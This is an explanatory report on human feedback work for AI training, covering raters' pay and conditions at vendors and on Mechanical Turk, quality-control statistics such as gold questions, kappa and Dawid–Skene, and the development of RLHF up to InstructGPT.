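# Human feedback work in AI training: pay, conditions and the prospect of coaching roles

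## What AI feedback workers do and who employs them

Human feedback work is paid work in which people judge, correct or write the material that artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from. Feedback workers, or raters, draw boxes around cars in photographs, choose the better of two chatbot answers, write answers for a chatbot to imitate, and write the criteria a computer will use to grade later answers. They rarely work directly for the company whose product they improve. Most work through a vendor, a business that recruits people and sells the data they produce to AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta.

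Online work of this kind dates to 2005, when Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a website where companies post microtasks that take seconds or minutes and pay by the piece. Twenty years later, vendors also recruit lawyers, doctors and writers. Some forecasters expect people to move from giving isolated labels to coaching AI systems, much as an experienced colleague trains a new one. Testing that forecast requires knowing what raters do now and how much say they have in it.

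### Why a model needs human judgement

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns in three stages, which Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains for general readers. In the first, the developer trains the model on huge quantities of text, much of it from the web, with no human labels. The model can then continue almost any passage plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a medical question may be another question or bad advice, and this stage doesn't teach the model which continuation would help the person asking. In the second stage, people supply examples of good responses and the model learns to imitate them. The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

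RLHF relies on people often finding it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the ideal one. The model produces several answers to the same question, and raters say which they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would score an answer no rater has seen. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A few seconds of one rater's judgement, mistaken or not, can therefore affect a great many later answers.

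Some skills depend much less on raters. A model can learn programming largely by trial and error because a computer can check whether code runs. A computer can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement in the same way. Developers responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what makes work in their fields good, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of the article that The Verge and New York Magazine ran as "You Could Be Next".

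### From the developer to the worker

One of the people in that article is Katya, a pseudonym for a former journalist who had moved into content marketing and then lost that work to AI. She took a job with Mercor, a vendor that began in 2023 as a recruitment site for engineers. A program named Melvin interviewed her through her webcam. Mercor then had her sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software, and added her to a chat channel where several hundred people were already writing questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a list of what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers never told Katya whose model she was training, referring only to "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, while she was saving for the first and last months' rent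 on a flat. Some days later, a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled.

The vendor in the middle of such a chain may be an outsourcing firm or a crowdwork platform. Outsourcing firms typically employ or contract people to deliver a service, often from a labelling office. On crowdwork platforms, a large pool of remote workers takes jobs one at a time. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by how workers are managed, which is by people in outsourcing firms and by algorithms on platforms. In practice, some companies are hard to classify. Silva's study for the research organisation SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counts Appen among the outsourcing firms, while *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) lists it with the microtask platforms that people join as independent "work providers".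 A chain can also include more than one vendor. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google products, employs some of them itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, the Communications Workers of America found in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025).

The developer pays the vendor, and the vendor or platform sets the worker's rate, sometimes by formula. Former employees of Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, described a mechanism like surge pricing for taxis. Privacy International reports that it changed pay according to how many annotators were available and how quickly the client needed the data. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that outsourcing lets AI producers avoid any responsibility for managing workers or setting their wages. That is formally true, but developers still influence the rate. Silva found that a single client can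 account for between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, while the large developers use many vendors and can shop around.

US raters on Appen's Google project organised and won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which had brought in roughly 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, and said it was moving the work to new suppliers for efficiency. The raters' jobs depended on Google's decision, though the timing does not prove that the pay rise prompted it. Appen cut at least 100 direct employees, and the number of independent contributors who lost work is unknown.

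A sale higher up the chain can have the same effect. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, Google cut ties with the vendor, reportedly to keep its plans from a competitor. A month later Scale AI announced that it was cutting 200 full-time employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale AI told Silva that no evidence linked Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

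Vendors can also end the work, and although workers can quit, they have no comparable power over the project. According to CWA, vendors' automated systems flag raters who miss a target and may suspend them until they pass a new test. Wilkins reported in Futurism that companies like Mercor had scrapped thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates.

Workers often receive little information beyond the instructions for their current task. Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know that the platform belongs to Scale AI, and their projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia, who often could not find out which company they were labelling for, or whether a person or an AI agent was assessing their work. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common this is. Companies also withhold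 information from outsiders. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used. Silva had to rely on press reports, union statements and company publications, and found at least 30 vendors working for those three companies, Microsoft and Nvidia, including 18 that apparently worked for Amazon.

### The main tasks

Labelling is the oldest of the tasks. Most of the people Yang interviewed did general jobs, such as drawing rectangles called bounding boxes around objects in images, for drones, self-driving cars and vending machines. Unusual cases make the work difficult. A worker marking clothes in photographs has to know whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as a shirt, and trainees have complained of conflicting instructions on such points.

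In comparison tasks, workers see two outputs and say which is better. Kirn Gill II rates search results for the vendor Telus. Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm, and Gill ranks the two pages of results by their quality and how well they meet the user's need. Chatbot raters compare two answers in the same way. Other tasks involve scoring a single conversation. In her second Mercor job, Katya graded a chatbot's conversations with real users on whether it had followed instructions and struck a suitable tone. Many of the users seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Some raters told CWA they were frustrated that they could not give the nuanced feedback that might have improved the tool.

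Workers also write example answers themselves, which the model learns to copy. Katya's first project began this way, with an invented question and the best reply she could write. The list of criteria that followed was a rubric. For example, a rubric for an advertisement for a flat might give three points for stating the rent and two for keeping under a hundred words, and take off five for mentioning a balcony that the flat does not have. Another model can then score thousands of advertisements against the rubric, which gives the developer something close to the automatic tests that already existed for programming.

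Some workers do red-teaming, which means trying to get a model to produce unsafe output. A worker might ask a chatbot for self-harm instructions in several different ways and record which attempts succeed. Developers continue some of this testing after release.

Supervising an agent is harder to find among vendors' jobs. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with many steps, such as going through a company's unpaid invoices and writing to the customers. The supervisor watches the agent work and can approve a step, stop the agent or redirect it. CWA sorts data work into six kinds, none of which is supervising agents. The closest is what the union calls "fauxtomation", in which people quietly carry out the central functions of a supposedly automatic system. One of its examples is the technicians who guide "autonomous" vehicles from hundreds of miles away. Their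 role is similar to that of a person supervising an agent that does office work.

### How many people do this work

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who do this work. *Discipline and Label* (2024) points out that statistics on annotators are often proprietary, and the usual public sources do not provide a count either. The World Bank notes that household surveys may group gig workers with day labourers or the self-employed, and that tax returns may not distinguish between them.

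The available figures measure different things. CWA estimates that the makers of the underlying models rely on "likely tens of thousands" of workers, and says that public data do not allow an exact number. Mercor alone claims about 30,000 professionals a week on its platform. Oxford Economics (2025), in a study that Scale AI paid for, estimated that data annotation in the United States supported earning opportunities for nearly 200,000 people, plus 9,000 full-time jobs. As a vendor, Scale AI has an interest in a large number, but most of the gap probably comes from the definition. The 200,000 figure counts anyone with earnings from annotation, not full-time jobs. Scale AI's own summary says that 94 per cent of respondents also had other work, studies or caring duties.

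Estimates of the industry's size in dollars are no more certain. Oxford Economics expects the American market alone to reach between $10.3 billion and $19 billion by 2030. A market research firm that Silva cites forecasts revenue of $10.2 billion for the whole sector in 2034. The two forecasts cannot both be right unless they define the industry very differently.

The much larger numbers in circulation come from misreading an estimate of all online gig work. RESET's *"Magic" AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South* says that between 154 and 435 million people curate and label training data, and credits the World Bank. The source is *Working Without Borders* (Datta and Chen, 2023), which counts all online gig workers, including freelance programmers and writers who may never have labelled anything. *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (Casilli, 2023) also points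 out how broad this total is. The lower figure estimates registered workers. The upper figure comes from a survey and includes "marginal" workers, who spend less than ten hours a week on gigs and earn less than a quarter of their income from them.

The number of registered workers is a poor guide to how many people do the work. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?*, found 163 million profiles on online labour platforms but estimated that only about 19 million of them, fewer than one in eight, had ever obtained work. The same caution applies to Amazon's advertised figure of "over 500,000" contractors on Mechanical Turk.

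Counts based on American platforms also miss workers in China, who cannot use those platforms, according to Yang. The Chinese government is extending its data-labelling pilot programmes to a total of 39 cities, according to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026). Pidoux and colleagues mapped where 17 large firms operate across 43 African countries, which is easier to establish than how many people the firms employ. For now the evidence supports estimates of tens of thousands of people working for the leading developers and perhaps 200,000 Americans with some income from annotation, but it does not support any world total.

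### What would count as coaching

Job titles are not enough to tell whether raters are becoming coaches, because "AI trainer" is already a common title and the Pulitzer Center found the platform Mindrift presenting microtasks as AI training or tutoring. On one Mindrift project, workers got a place by being the fastest to post elephant emojis. To make the idea testable, this report defines a coaching role as one in which a person sets goals and standards for an AI system and explains its errors over time. Four questions distinguish this role from the tasks above.

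1. Does the person explain errors, or only score them? Choosing the left-hand answer records a preference. Writing that the right-hand answer gives the wrong dose records a reason, which may apply to other answers too.
2. Does the person follow one system over time? A coach has to see whether last week's correction worked.
3. Does the person set the goals or standards? Applying a client's guidelines does not count. Writing a rubric does, at least in part.
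4. Does the person have authority to stop or redirect the system?

Gill's comparisons meet none of these conditions. Katya did set standards, within a client's brief, but only for two days and for a model she could not name or stop. The technician who guides a car remotely can redirect it, so the role is supervisory. It would become coaching if the technician also decided what counted as good driving, explained the car's mistakes in a form its developers could use for training, and stayed long enough to see whether the driving improved.

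## Pay and quality checks on microtask platforms, 2005–2019

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 for work that was easy for people but hard for computers at the time, such as tagging photographs, transcribing recordings and filtering adult content. It closed the platform in September 2026. Most early research on microtask work is about Mechanical Turk, so the best evidence of what the work paid and how buyers checked it comes from there.

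### How a task worked

Buyers on Mechanical Turk were called "requesters". A requester with 10,000 photographs to tag would post 10,000 tasks, set a price for each (the minimum was one cent) and decide which workers could take them. A worker accepted a task from the list, did it and submitted the answer, which the requester then approved or rejected. The worker was paid only if the answer was approved, but the requester could still use a rejected answer. A worker who ran into trouble could "return" the task unfinished, for no pay but without a rejection.

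Requesters had some reason to want the power to withhold payment, since they were hiring strangers, some of whom clicked at random, and this was the simplest defence. But the requester was the only judge of the work, and workers complained that Amazon would not arbitrate. Disputing a rejection over a few cents could also take longer than doing the task.

For the International Labour Organization (ILO) report *Digital labour platforms and the future of work*, Berg, Furrer and colleagues (2018) surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk and four similar platforms. Almost nine in ten had had work rejected or payment refused at least once. Among those with at least six months' experience, only 12 per cent thought all their rejections were justified, while half thought only some were. Workers tend to judge their own mistakes leniently, but many also said that requesters gave no reason for rejections,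 so they could not tell whether they were fair.

A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rating, the share of submitted tasks that requesters had accepted. Requesters used this rating to decide who could see their work, for example by admitting only people above 95 per cent. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) found that more than a third of the tasks it logged had an approval-rate requirement. Requesters could also block individual workers. Workers believed that about three blocks in six months could lead to a suspended account, but Amazon did not tell them the rule.

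### What workers earned

Hara and colleagues measured pay using logs from a browser plug-in that showed workers the effective hourly rate of tasks. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the plug-in recorded when 2,676 workers accepted each of 3.8 million tasks and when they submitted or returned it. The researchers divided each worker's total rewards by their total time and found a median wage of $1.77 an hour and a mean of $3.13. Only 111 workers, about 4 per cent, averaged more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

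The researchers tested a weakness in the calculation. Workers often accepted several tasks at once so that nobody else could take them, which meant the same time was counted more than once. When the researchers counted overlapping time only once, the median rose to $2.11. When they also included gaps of up to a minute between tasks, it fell to $1.99. The median was therefore close to $2 an hour under all three methods.

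The wage may not be representative of all workers, because the people in the sample chose to install the plug-in and experienced workers may not have bothered. The median also counts every account equally, so it describes a typical account better than a typical hour of work. Half of the workers logged about six hours of work or less, and 135 completed only one task.

Not all requesters paid poorly. The average requester rate was $11.58 an hour and the median was $4.57, but some of the worst payers posted huge amounts of work. Pay also varied by task. The median was $1.24 an hour for transcribing data and $8.94 for rating and categorising images, articles and videos, which is much closer to what AI raters do now. Most of those better-paid tasks were video evaluations, so the higher figure may not apply to other kinds of rating.

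Berg and colleagues asked workers directly. The ILO surveyed 3,500 people in 75 countries in 2015 and 2017, asking what they earned in a typical week and how many hours they spent on paid and unpaid activity. The 2017 results, in US dollars, were:

| Workers | Median per hour of paid work | Median per hour of all work |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, United States | 7.50 | 5.63 |
| Mechanical Turk, India | 2.14 | 1.67 |
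| Prolific | 4.55 | 3.56 |
| Clickworker | 3.19 | 2.13 |
| Microworkers | 1.60 | 1.01 |
| CrowdFlower | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| All platforms | 3.00 | 2.16 |

The American median of $5.63 is far above the $2 in the logs. Hara and colleagues could not separate workers by country, but about three-quarters of the workers on Mechanical Turk were American at the time of the 2017 survey, so low pay in India cannot explain the whole gap. Memory probably explains some of it, because people asked about a typical week may forget the tasks they gave up on. The plug-in, by contrast, counted every minute a task stayed open, even when the worker was away from the desk. The true figure for a regular American worker could lie anywhere between the two. Even on the higher estimate, 64 per cent of the Americans surveyed earned less than the federal minimum once they counted unpaid time.

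Comparing pay across countries in dollars also exaggerates some differences. Adjusted for local prices, median earnings in India and the United States were almost equal in 2017. The work was still insecure for both groups. About a third of all respondents relied on microtasks as their main income, and only 16 per cent of that third had a pension or retirement plan.

Neither study is specifically about AI training. Only 8 per cent of the ILO's respondents did AI training tasks, while 65 per cent answered surveys or took part in experiments. The ILO recruited respondents by posting its questionnaire on the platforms, which would tend to attract people who like surveys. The wages are best read as the going rate for microtasks in general, when labelling was one of many kinds.

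### From the advertised rate to the hourly wage

Take a task that pays 10 cents and takes one minute. The advertised rate is $6 an hour. In one session a worker completes 60 of these tasks and the requester approves them all, which makes an hour's work and $6. The session also includes some time that earns nothing:

- 10 minutes looking for tasks;
- 4 minutes on an unpaid qualification test;
- 3 minutes on a task with a broken form, which the worker returns;
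- 3 minutes on three further tasks, which the requester rejects.

The worker has earned $6 in 80 minutes, or $4.50 an hour. Workers said requesters often underestimated how long tasks would take. If each task here takes 90 seconds instead, the same $6 takes 111.5 minutes to earn and the wage drops to $3.23 an hour. If this is the worker's first session, the approval rating is 60 out of 63, or 95.2 per cent. One more rejection would bring it below 95 per cent and exclude the worker from every task with that threshold.

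The 20 unpaid minutes in this example match the ILO's average for each hour of paid work. Respondents reported 18.6 paid and 6.2 unpaid hours a week, so a quarter of their working time was unpaid. Taking a quarter off the average rate of $4.43 gives $3.32, almost exactly the $3.31 that Berg and colleagues report. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How* (2020) gives the figure as 20 unpaid minutes in "every hour", which would mean a third of working time was unpaid. Its range of $2 to $6.50 an hour covers the averages for different platforms, and many individual workers earned less than $2.

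Unpaid time in the Mechanical Turk logs included 45,778 hours on returned tasks, 4,603 hours in the gaps between tasks and only 240 hours on rejected work. Rejected work made up 0.7 per cent of the time spent on tasks whose outcome the plug-in had captured. The total for returned tasks is probably too high. Half of them lasted under 30 seconds, but the average was more than six minutes, which suggests that a small number were left open for a long time. Some of the hours on returned tasks also overlap with other work.

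Rejection appears minor in this breakdown, although workers worried about it constantly. Hara and colleagues suggest this may be because people returned tasks to avoid being rejected. If someone spends five minutes on a task, finds the instructions ambiguous and gives up for fear of a bad rating, the log records the lost time as a return. Rejection rates also varied a good deal. In the ILO survey, 18 per cent of experienced workers said that requesters had refused more than a tenth of their work.

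Higher pay per task did not solve the shortage of tasks. Prolific, a British platform for academic surveys, asked researchers to pay at least £5 an hour, but only for time spent on the survey. Most Prolific workers in a small survey by the German union IG Metall said they spent just over an hour looking for work for each hour they worked, which would cut £5 an hour to less than £2.50. The ILO's larger survey implies a much smaller loss on Prolific, of around a fifth, so the union's figure may be extreme. A one-minute survey at £18 an hour pays 30 pence, and a worker would need to find 2,250 of them to fill a 37.5-hour week. Across all the platforms, 88 per cent of respondents wanted more microtask work than they could get.

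### Workers start rating the requesters

Mechanical Turk gave every worker a rating but had no rating for requesters. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, then doctoral students, built Turkopticon, a website and browser plug-in that went live in 2009 and let workers rate requesters on pay, speed of payment, fairness in judging work and willingness to answer messages. Workers could check a requester's record before accepting a task. By April 2018 they had posted more than 430,000 reviews of over 60,000 requesters.

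An independent experiment in 2014 found that Turkopticon's reviews also helped requesters who treated workers well. Their tasks filled faster, often with more experienced workers who did better work. This account comes from Berg and colleagues, including Silberman, but they acknowledge the project's problems. Turkopticon relied on volunteers and had no income. It struggled with harassment, requesters who reviewed themselves, and angry workers who opened several accounts to post the same complaint. It could warn workers about a requester but had no way to recover their money.

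In 2014 a group of workers and researchers wrote the Dynamo Guidelines for academics who used Mechanical Turk. The group asked American researchers to pay at least the US minimum wage, at a time when $2 or $3 an hour was common, and explained how to avoid accidentally harming workers. Some requesters used the block button to stop a person from taking the same survey twice, unaware that it counted against the worker. Just over 75 requesters had signed the guidelines by 2018. Hara and colleagues' logs contain nearly 20,000 requesters, although the guidelines were only for the academics among them.

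In the ILO survey, 58 per cent of workers did not know of an online forum where they could get advice, and only 5 per cent had discussed their microtask work with a union.

### Gold questions and repeated labels

An approval rating summarized a worker's past work, but requesters also needed to know whether new answers were correct. Checking each one by hand would have defeated the purpose of hiring a crowd.

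Gold questions are one solution. The requester or an expert carefully answers a small set of items, which the requester then hides among the ordinary tasks. Workers who get too many wrong lose access to the job, and the requester may also discard their other answers.

A pass mark high enough to exclude most careless workers can also exclude some very good ones. Suppose a worker must get at least eight of ten yes-or-no gold questions right. Someone who guesses at random has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. A worker who is right 60 per cent of the time has a 17 per cent chance, and one who is right 90 per cent of the time has a 93 per cent chance.

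This assumes that the answer key is correct. If two of the ten answers are wrong, the 90 per cent worker's chance of passing falls to about 50 per cent, while the random guesser's chance stays the same. Workers on CrowdFlower described this kind of problem to the ILO. One in Morocco said that people who failed a quiz could not see which answers had counted against them, so they could not dispute a mistake in it.

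In repeated labelling, the requester gives the same item to several workers and takes the majority answer, which requires no answer key. If three workers are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. With five workers, this rises to 94 per cent. Accuracy improves much less when the workers are weak. Five workers who are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a correct majority on only 68 per cent of items, so a single 80 per cent worker would be more accurate and require one payment per item instead of five.

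### Agreement corrected for chance

When several people label the same items, requesters often report how often the labels match. The raw percentage can mislead if one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters read the same 100 comments and each mark 10 as abusive, but only 4 comments are marked by both. They agree on 88 of the 100 comments, and 84 of those are comments that both left unmarked.

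Most of that agreement would have happened anyway. If each rater had picked 10 comments at random, both would have marked a given comment with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and both would have passed it with probability 0.9 × 0.9. That adds up to 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater agreement, removes this chance component:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

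Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each rater had marked half of the comments as abusive and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.76. Kappa is low in the first case because the raters disagreed on most of the possible cases of abuse, which are the comments that matter most. At least one rater marked 16 comments as abusive, but both marked only 4 of them.

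Kappa does not show which rater is right. Two people who share a misunderstanding can agree perfectly.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way around this in 1979. Their problem concerned medical records, in which several clinicians might question the same patient and write down different answers. Because nobody knew the true answer, they could not count each clinician's errors directly.

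Suppose three raters with known accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 judge an item that is equally likely to be a yes or a no. The first says yes and the other two say no, so the majority vote is no.

If the true answer is yes, the chance of seeing these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If the true answer is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The same comparison can be made with odds. The strong rater's vote favours yes by 9 to 1, and each weak vote against it multiplies those odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds. This gives odds of 9 × (2/3)² = 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8 that the answer is yes. Six of the weaker raters would all have to vote no to outweigh the strong one.

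The harder part is finding the accuracies in the first place. The Dawid–Skene method starts from a rough guess and improves it:

1. Take the majority answer on each item as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each rater's answers with it and estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every item, giving more weight to raters with low error rates, as in the example above.
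4. Use these probabilities to estimate the error rates again, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

This may look circular, but the pattern of agreement contains real information. Over many items, the 0.9 rater would agree with each of the 0.6 raters 58 per cent of the time, because both are right on 54 per cent of items and both wrong on 4 per cent. The two weaker raters would agree with each other only 52 per cent of the time. A requester who sees just these three percentages can work backwards. Define a rater's skill as twice the accuracy minus one, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, then for any pair:

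skill of one × skill of the other = 2 × agreement − 1

The three products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of the strong rater's skill. The rater's skill is therefore 0.8 and their accuracy 0.9. This calculation uses no gold questions.

The full method also allows for raters who err in one direction, such as someone who catches every abusive comment but flags many harmless ones. It still requires most raters to do better than guessing, because raters who were always wrong would agree with each other as much as raters who were always right. Its biggest weakness is that it assumes people make their mistakes independently. If the two weaker raters misread the same slang in the same way, they will agree often, and the method will wrongly score them as the reliable ones. A few gold questions can expose this error, which is a good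 reason to use them alongside the method.

### Whether higher pay buys better work

Early experiments did not support the idea that paying workers more produces better labels. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, then at Yahoo Research, reported on a task in which workers put shuffled traffic-camera images, taken two seconds apart, back in order. Watts told The Pennsylvania Gazette that this was quite difficult when the traffic moved slowly. People who earned more per task did more tasks, but they sorted the images no more accurately.

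Mason and Watts put this down to anchoring. Workers who were paid more also thought the work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than anyone else. The payment structure did make a difference in a second experiment, where a quota that paid for each finished puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They offered 1,000 American workers on Mechanical Turk 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. After accepting, some workers learned that they would get another dollar whatever they did, some learned that they would get it only if they found 75 per cent of the errors that other workers had found, and some heard nothing about a bonus. Half of each group were also guaranteed the basic 50 cents if they found at least one error.

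Among workers without the guarantee, both bonuses raised the average by 1.3 errors. The conditional bonus was cheaper because the researchers paid it only to workers who reached the target. The gain is modest for an offer that tripled the pay, and the statistical evidence is moderate. In the group with no bonus, the guarantee reduced performance by 1.5 errors. Workers who knew their payment was safe tried less hard, which suggests that the others worked partly out of fear of rejection.

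Ho and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies had different results. When workers don't know how good their work must be, a larger payment gives them more to lose, so they take more care. Mason and Watts had given detailed instructions, which may have told workers what standard was expected. The size of a bonus matters too. One earlier study had offered 3 cents on top of 30, perhaps too little to be worth any effort. Another compared bonuses of 4 to 32 cents on a task that paid one cent and found no difference, possibly because even the smallest bonus was four times the basic pay.

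The effect of bonuses also depends on the type of task. Ho and colleagues tested four tasks and found that bonuses helped only where workers who spent longer did better. Extra time helps someone find spelling mistakes in an article, but not name a bird in a photograph if they have never heard of it. Payment can also encourage haste. *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* compared volunteers with workers on several pay schemes and found that requesters could use money to trade quality for speed.

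Higher pay reliably led workers to do more work. It also improved quality when extra care could improve the answer and workers had a reason to take that care. These experiments were short, and Ho and colleagues let each person do the proofreading only once, so they could not show whether decent pay keeps skilled raters on a platform for months. Retention may matter more to a developer than finding a few extra errors in a single session.

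Shaw, Horton and Chen tried another approach, linking payment to other workers' answers, in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), which compared fourteen social and financial schemes. In a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the researchers report that workers with no special incentive averaged 2.08 correct answers, and that the two best schemes added almost half an answer. One docked pay when a worker disagreed with the others. The other, the "Bayesian Truth Serum", asked workers to give their own answers and predict those of their peers. Ho and colleagues, however, describe the effects of most of the schemes as small.

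### When disagreement is information

Paying workers to agree makes sense if every question has one right answer, but otherwise it gives a worker who disagrees with the majority a financial reason to hide it. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Consensus Trap* that much of the data used in machine learning has this flaw. They reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found that dataset builders commonly treat disagreement as noise and remove it by majority vote or by statistical methods such as Dawid–Skene. The result is called the "ground truth", though in their view the builders have manufactured it through their choice of raters, instructions and rules for combining answers.

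Raters are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. In research on street safety in the Global South, men's ratings failed to capture the risks that women perceived. Suppose 60 men and 40 women judge whether a street feels safe at night. If 80 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women say yes, the street gets 58 of 100 votes and is labelled "safe". Measured against that label, the men look 80 per cent accurate and the women 25 per cent. If the pattern repeats across a city, a Dawid–Skene calculation will give the women's ratings less weight, although the women may be reporting their own experience accurately.

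The argument does not apply to every label. A word in Ho and colleagues' proofreading task was either misspelt or not, and a worker who missed a misspelling made an error. The review also leans towards researchers interested in the social side of the question. Of its 346 papers, 256 come from three conferences on human-computer interaction, cooperative work and fairness, and only 18 from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The review documents a real problem but cannot show what share of all training data is affected.

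Requesters can often find out why raters disagree. If the same person sees an item again a week later, a settled opinion will recur but a slip of attention probably will not. If raters of every background split on the same few items, those items or the instructions are probably at fault, as with the shirt reflected in a mirror. If raters split by sex, age, dialect or a similar trait, the label depends on who was asked, and adding more raters from the same pool will only make the majority look more certain.

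Munir and colleagues describe several ways to keep this information. A dataset can store every rater's answer instead of one final label, and a model can learn to predict how different groups would respond. Raters can also write down their reasons, which helps distinguish a considered minority view from a careless click. These methods cost more because they need more raters per item and more time from each, and some require workers to disclose personal details to a company they may not be able to identify. Developers also have to make a decision that a majority vote had hidden. The designers of an app that recommends walking routes, for example, would still have to choose a street, but they would know that most of the women had called this one unsafe.

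## How raters' preferences came to train chatbots, 2017–2022

Good behaviour can be harder to label than a photograph of a car, because people broadly agree on what a car looks like but may not be able to say exactly what good behaviour consists of. This was a practical problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward function, a formula that scores what it does. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward. But a programmer who wants a robot to scramble an egg has to build a formula from the robot's sensor readings, and the robot may score well without scrambling the egg.

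In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked contractors to watch pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better clip. Contractors could also call the two equal or impossible to compare. They had a task description of a sentence or two and took three to five seconds over a typical pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, while the robot or game-player learned to do whatever the reward model scored highly.

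This took surprisingly few comparisons. With 700 comparisons from a person, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward function. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the program improved a good deal on most of the Atari games but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

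The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips and land upright, a task nobody had a formula for. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. They made the comparisons themselves, so contractors might have needed more.

Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare two clips consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports the same problem with text from an early version of the project, in which raters scored each output from 1 to 10. Two good raters often used the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as raters got used to the model's changing output, so a text that got a 7 in the first week might get a 5 in the third. Comparisons largely avoid both problems because the same person judges both texts at the same time.

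Raters also had to keep working as the program learned. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model was trained only on early clips, which captured part of what mattered. A program playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies.

OpenAI then applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). In the 2019 project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. To avoid this, the researchers gave raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. Raters then agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). The researchers used about 65,000 comparisons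 to train a small model. Raters preferred its summaries to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

### The four steps

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended this from summaries to almost any written request. They started with GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had built in 2020, and called the result InstructGPT. It was the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. The procedure had four steps:

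1. **Example answers.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, most of which they had also invented. GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** For another set of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one sitting yielded many comparisons.
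3. **Reward model.** The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The chatbot practised on some 31,000 customer prompts, with the reward model and no person judging its answers. A penalty discouraged the chatbot from drifting too far from the version trained on examples, since the reward model's scores are less reliable for text unlike anything it has seen.

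Developers can repeat the last three steps, with contractors comparing answers from the newest version. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 on 85 per cent of prompts. They even preferred a version less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. The reinforcement learning for the largest model used under 2 per cent of the computing that had gone into GPT-3, so the contractors' judgements greatly improved the model with little extra computing.

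### Turning choices into scores

The reward model has to turn a pile of choices into numbers. It does this with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which works much like the rating system in chess. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B has the score r_B, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

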